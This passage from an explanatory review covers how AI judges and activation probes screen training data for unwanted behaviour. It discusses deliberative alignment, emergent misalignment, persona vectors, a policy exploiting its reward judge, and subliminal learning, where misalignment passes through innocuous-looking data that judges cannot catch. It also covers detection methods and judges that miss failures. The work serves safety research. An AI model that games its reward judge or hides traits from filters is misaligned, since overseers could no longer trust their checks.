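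Periodic human checks could find faults that every model has missed. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's exploit by reading its responses, which the reference and GPT-4.1 had both rated highly. A small check is enough if the problem is obvious. If a tenth of the responses contain an exploit that a reader would recognise, reading 30 gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one. A gradual loss of quality takes more work to detect. When people compare responses from the current policy and an earlier version on 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so they would notice a win rate of 40% but could easily miss one of 47%. The checks also have to continue throughout training, because an exploit may appear only after hundreds of steps.

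## Judges that screen training data for unwanted behaviour

Developers also use judges to keep out examples that could teach a model to behave badly. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* argues that human feedback on routine safety tasks is often inefficient to collect and can go out of date when safety policies change. A judge can score the data again under the new policy. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, scoring about 378,000 preference pairs with GPT-5-mini cost $500.

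### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI used a judge of this kind to train its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which uses no hand-labelled reasoning or answers. OpenAI takes a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data and gives it a prompt together with the safety rules for that kind of request. The model writes out its reasoning about the rules, then an answer. A judge that also has the rules scores the result, and OpenAI filters the examples by these scores. It removes the rules from the prompts before training, so the model has to learn to recall them. The same judge, which OpenAI calls a reward model, then supplies part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

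OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing malicious prompts written to get around safety training and at answering harmless prompts that look dangerous. The second result matters because a filter that favoured refusals would improve the first and worsen the second. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model on the unfiltered examples.

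Using one judge in both stages is also risky, because any kind of answer it wrongly accepts enters the training data and then earns rewards, which the policy can learn to exploit. The essay *on deliberative alignment* objects that the method makes the model judge its own outputs. A later paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model. To the extent that this is right, filtering the later training data comes too late to prevent that behaviour.

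### Removing openly harmful examples

Judges are good at finding harmful examples when the harm is visible in the text. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They had several filters rank the examples, removed the 6,000 that each ranked as most harmful, and trained a model on the rest:

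| Filter | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Activation probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of the text. The judge missed 163 harmful examples, but they had no visible effect in a test of 800 answers. This was an easy case, though, because half of the data was harmful and Rosser and Lee removed exactly the right number of examples. Developers normally don't know how much of their data is harmful or how many examples to remove.

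The same filters mostly failed on ordinary training data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its published instruction data and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a filter ranked as most responsible. In most cases this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples describe feelings or concerns as valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say so less often. Refusal of harmful requests was the exception, and both the judge and the probe found examples that affected it.

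The judge's instructions may explain part of the failure, because they listed signs such as deference and uncritical agreement, which have little to do with bold type. But Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, without using a judge, and the model used bold type in as many answers as before. Training on coding problems alone also brought out every habit except refusal, some less strongly than others. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, a judge could correctly identify every example of a habit without giving the developer a way to remove it. The experiments used a shortened form of training that updates only a small add-on to the model, so full-scale training might give different results.

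### Screening by activations

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to screen data with the activations of the model that will train on it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil". It compares the model's average activations for responses with and without the trait, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the formula for scoring a training example:

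score = v · (a_training − a_own)

Here v is the persona vector, a_training is the average activation for the response in the data, and a_own is the average for the response the model would have written itself. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a_training = (3, 2) and a_own = (1, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the model's own response also had activations of (3, 2), the score would be zero, because the example would not push the model further towards the trait. A version that leaves out a_own runs about 2.5 times as fast, but it gives both examples the same score of 3.4.

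Kowal and colleagues found that these scores worked well when the harmful training data resembled the situations in which they tested the model. Training on mathematical solutions with deliberate mistakes can also make a model misbehave in other situations, but the version that needs less compute sometimes failed to identify these harmful examples at all. It did much better on real conversations, where training on only the 5% it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on everything, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. Kowal and colleagues did not test a judge as a filter.

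Goodfire compared a probe with a language-model judge. After learning from preference pairs, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire built the probe from 150 requests on which the model had changed from refusing to complying, then ranked the preference pairs by how closely they matched that change. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful compliance by 63%, more than removing the 30,000 that a GPT-5-mini judge ranked highest. However, the judge did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. The probe cost about $30 to run, and the judge cost $500.

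In Rosser and Lee's test, the judge beat the probe by a wide margin. Goodfire's result probably conflicts with this because its two filters measured different things. Its judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one, while its probe was built from examples of the exact failure. The judge's early lead suggests that ranking by toxicity found the worst pairs but missed many that taught the same behaviour less crudely. However, the probe needs a model that has already gone wrong, so it can help repair a dataset after a bad training run but can't screen one beforehand.

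A model's activations can also identify risky examples that a judge would have no reason to reject. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless instruction data by how far each example moved a model's activations towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples became much easier to trick into giving harmful answers, while those trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones stayed safe.

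Both kinds of filter check only for what the developer has specified. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of training a model on false facts. Only the vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, separated the two datasets on every fact. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that such a detector can't flag a dataset that causes a failure nobody anticipated. A judge with a fixed list of criteria has much the same limitation.

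### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data in which no individual example contains anything unwanted. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers use a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a "teacher" model to love owls, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. After training, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and it can transmit misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

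Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a filter that left a judge nothing to find. It dropped every response that contained anything except numbers of the required length and separators. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 of the remaining lists from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, the rate depended on the system prompts in training and testing:

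| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| One naming ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the rate is highest when the two prompts match. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. This fragility makes the effect less likely to appear by accident, but also means a developer who tests a model under a different prompt could miss a trait that users will see.

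The effect also depends on the training method. These experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1. Blank and colleagues, too, saw subliminal learning only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The danger to a laboratory that trains all of a model's weights is therefore uncertain.

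### Why the student needs the same base

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about, if both started from the same weights. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a model that returns one number and learns by reducing its squared error. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J list how much each weight affects the output for some unrelated prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by J · Δ, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by η(J · Δ)J. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

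Δ · η(J · Δ)J = η(J · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. For example, with Δ = (1, 2) and J = (3, −1), the outputs differ by 1 and the student's weights change by η(3, −1). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of this change with Δ is η(3 − 2) = η, which is still positive.

If the student has a different base model, its weights affect the output differently from the teacher's. The two factors then no longer form a square, so the student can move in any direction. Even with a shared base model, the proof covers only a small step in the weights and doesn't guarantee that a trait will become visible, which fits the mixed results of the replications.

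Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They found that an instruction to love cats works much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but also slightly changes which numbers the model chooses. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference. When they removed the vector while the teacher wrote the number lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. The vector's effect on numbers is specific to each model. Qwen's own vectors improved its predictions of number lists from a biased Qwen teacher, while OLMo's vectors worsened OLMo's predictions of the same lists.

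### Patterns that no single example reveals

A judge can't catch this by checking examples one at a time, and neither can a human reader. Suppose a normal model starts half of its lists with an odd number and a biased model starts 52% of them that way. If either model is equally likely to be the source of a list, seeing that it starts with an odd number raises the probability that the biased model wrote it from 50% to only 51%, which is too little to justify rejecting it. But in 10,000 lists, the normal model would produce about 5,000 that start with an odd number, give or take 50, and the biased model about 5,200. Anyone who counted them and knew what the normal model would do could easily see the difference.

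Selection can itself create a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Long and Paulo trained Llama 3.2 1B, without a teacher, on random numbers from 0 to 999, leaving out the 27% that they calculated would do most to turn it away from elephants. The share of answers naming elephants as its favourite animal rose from 17% to 80%, while leaving out 27% at random had almost no effect. An ordinary filter is unlikely to do this by chance, because Long and Paulo chose the numbers deliberately and the most effective choice varied even between training runs of the same model. But a biased judge could pass on a trait in a similar way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a model that has been told to have a trait.

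Researchers have to examine whole datasets, or the models trained on them, to find such patterns. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the change from useful skills varies with the task. Suppose that three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 1 / 0.02 = 50 for the trait and 6 / 10.7 ≈ 0.56 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

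The full method applies the same idea to all the weights at once. It recovered animal preferences that nobody had specified in advance, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But it always returns some direction, so a person has to amplify that direction in the model and check whether the behaviour changes. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, and it requires a separate training run for each dataset. A developer who instead tests a trained student for one suspected trait should also test for similar ones, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's.

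### Rare failures and human checks

Even when failures are visible, most of a judge's flags can be wrong if failures are rare. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, studied this at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and uses 21 judges to look for failures such as unsafe advice, factual errors and responses that break off. These judges monitor the outputs of deployed products and do not select training data, but a filter for rare defects faces the same problem.

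Before the changes, a second model failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 flags raised in six months. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge lowered the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. A developer using that judge to filter data would have rejected almost nine tenths of the examples, although the data was no worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues chose a suitable model for each judge, rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, and ran most judges several times, raising a flag only if every run found a failure. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, increasing the share of flags that were correct from 0.6% to 49%. The new system also caught all 570 cases in a separate synthetic set of severe failures.

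These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team had used both sets to choose the final settings and the severe cases were meant to be obvious. Some judges were tested on only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

A developer who filters training data might want the opposite rule, rejecting an example if any run flags it. Suppose that each run catches 80% of moderately bad examples, wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and makes its errors independently. If all five runs must agree, the judge catches only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the bad examples. If one flag is enough, it catches nearly all of them and loses about 10% of the good ones. MagicSchool's rule makes sense when analysts have to read every flag, but wrongly rejecting a training example often does little harm. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their rule would not suit a system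 that blocks content before it reaches users.

The human checks at MagicSchool covered only cases that the judges had flagged. People reviewed all 88 of the later flags, while fixed rules did part of the checking for the earlier 4,002. Checking only flagged cases shows how many flags are wrong but not how many failures the judges missed. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which the author labelled all 54 outputs, regardless of the judge's verdict. The judge, a small local model, agreed with the author about safety risk on 72.2% of the outputs, less than the 79.6% it would have reached by calling every output safe. It identified none of the 11 outputs that the author considered risky.
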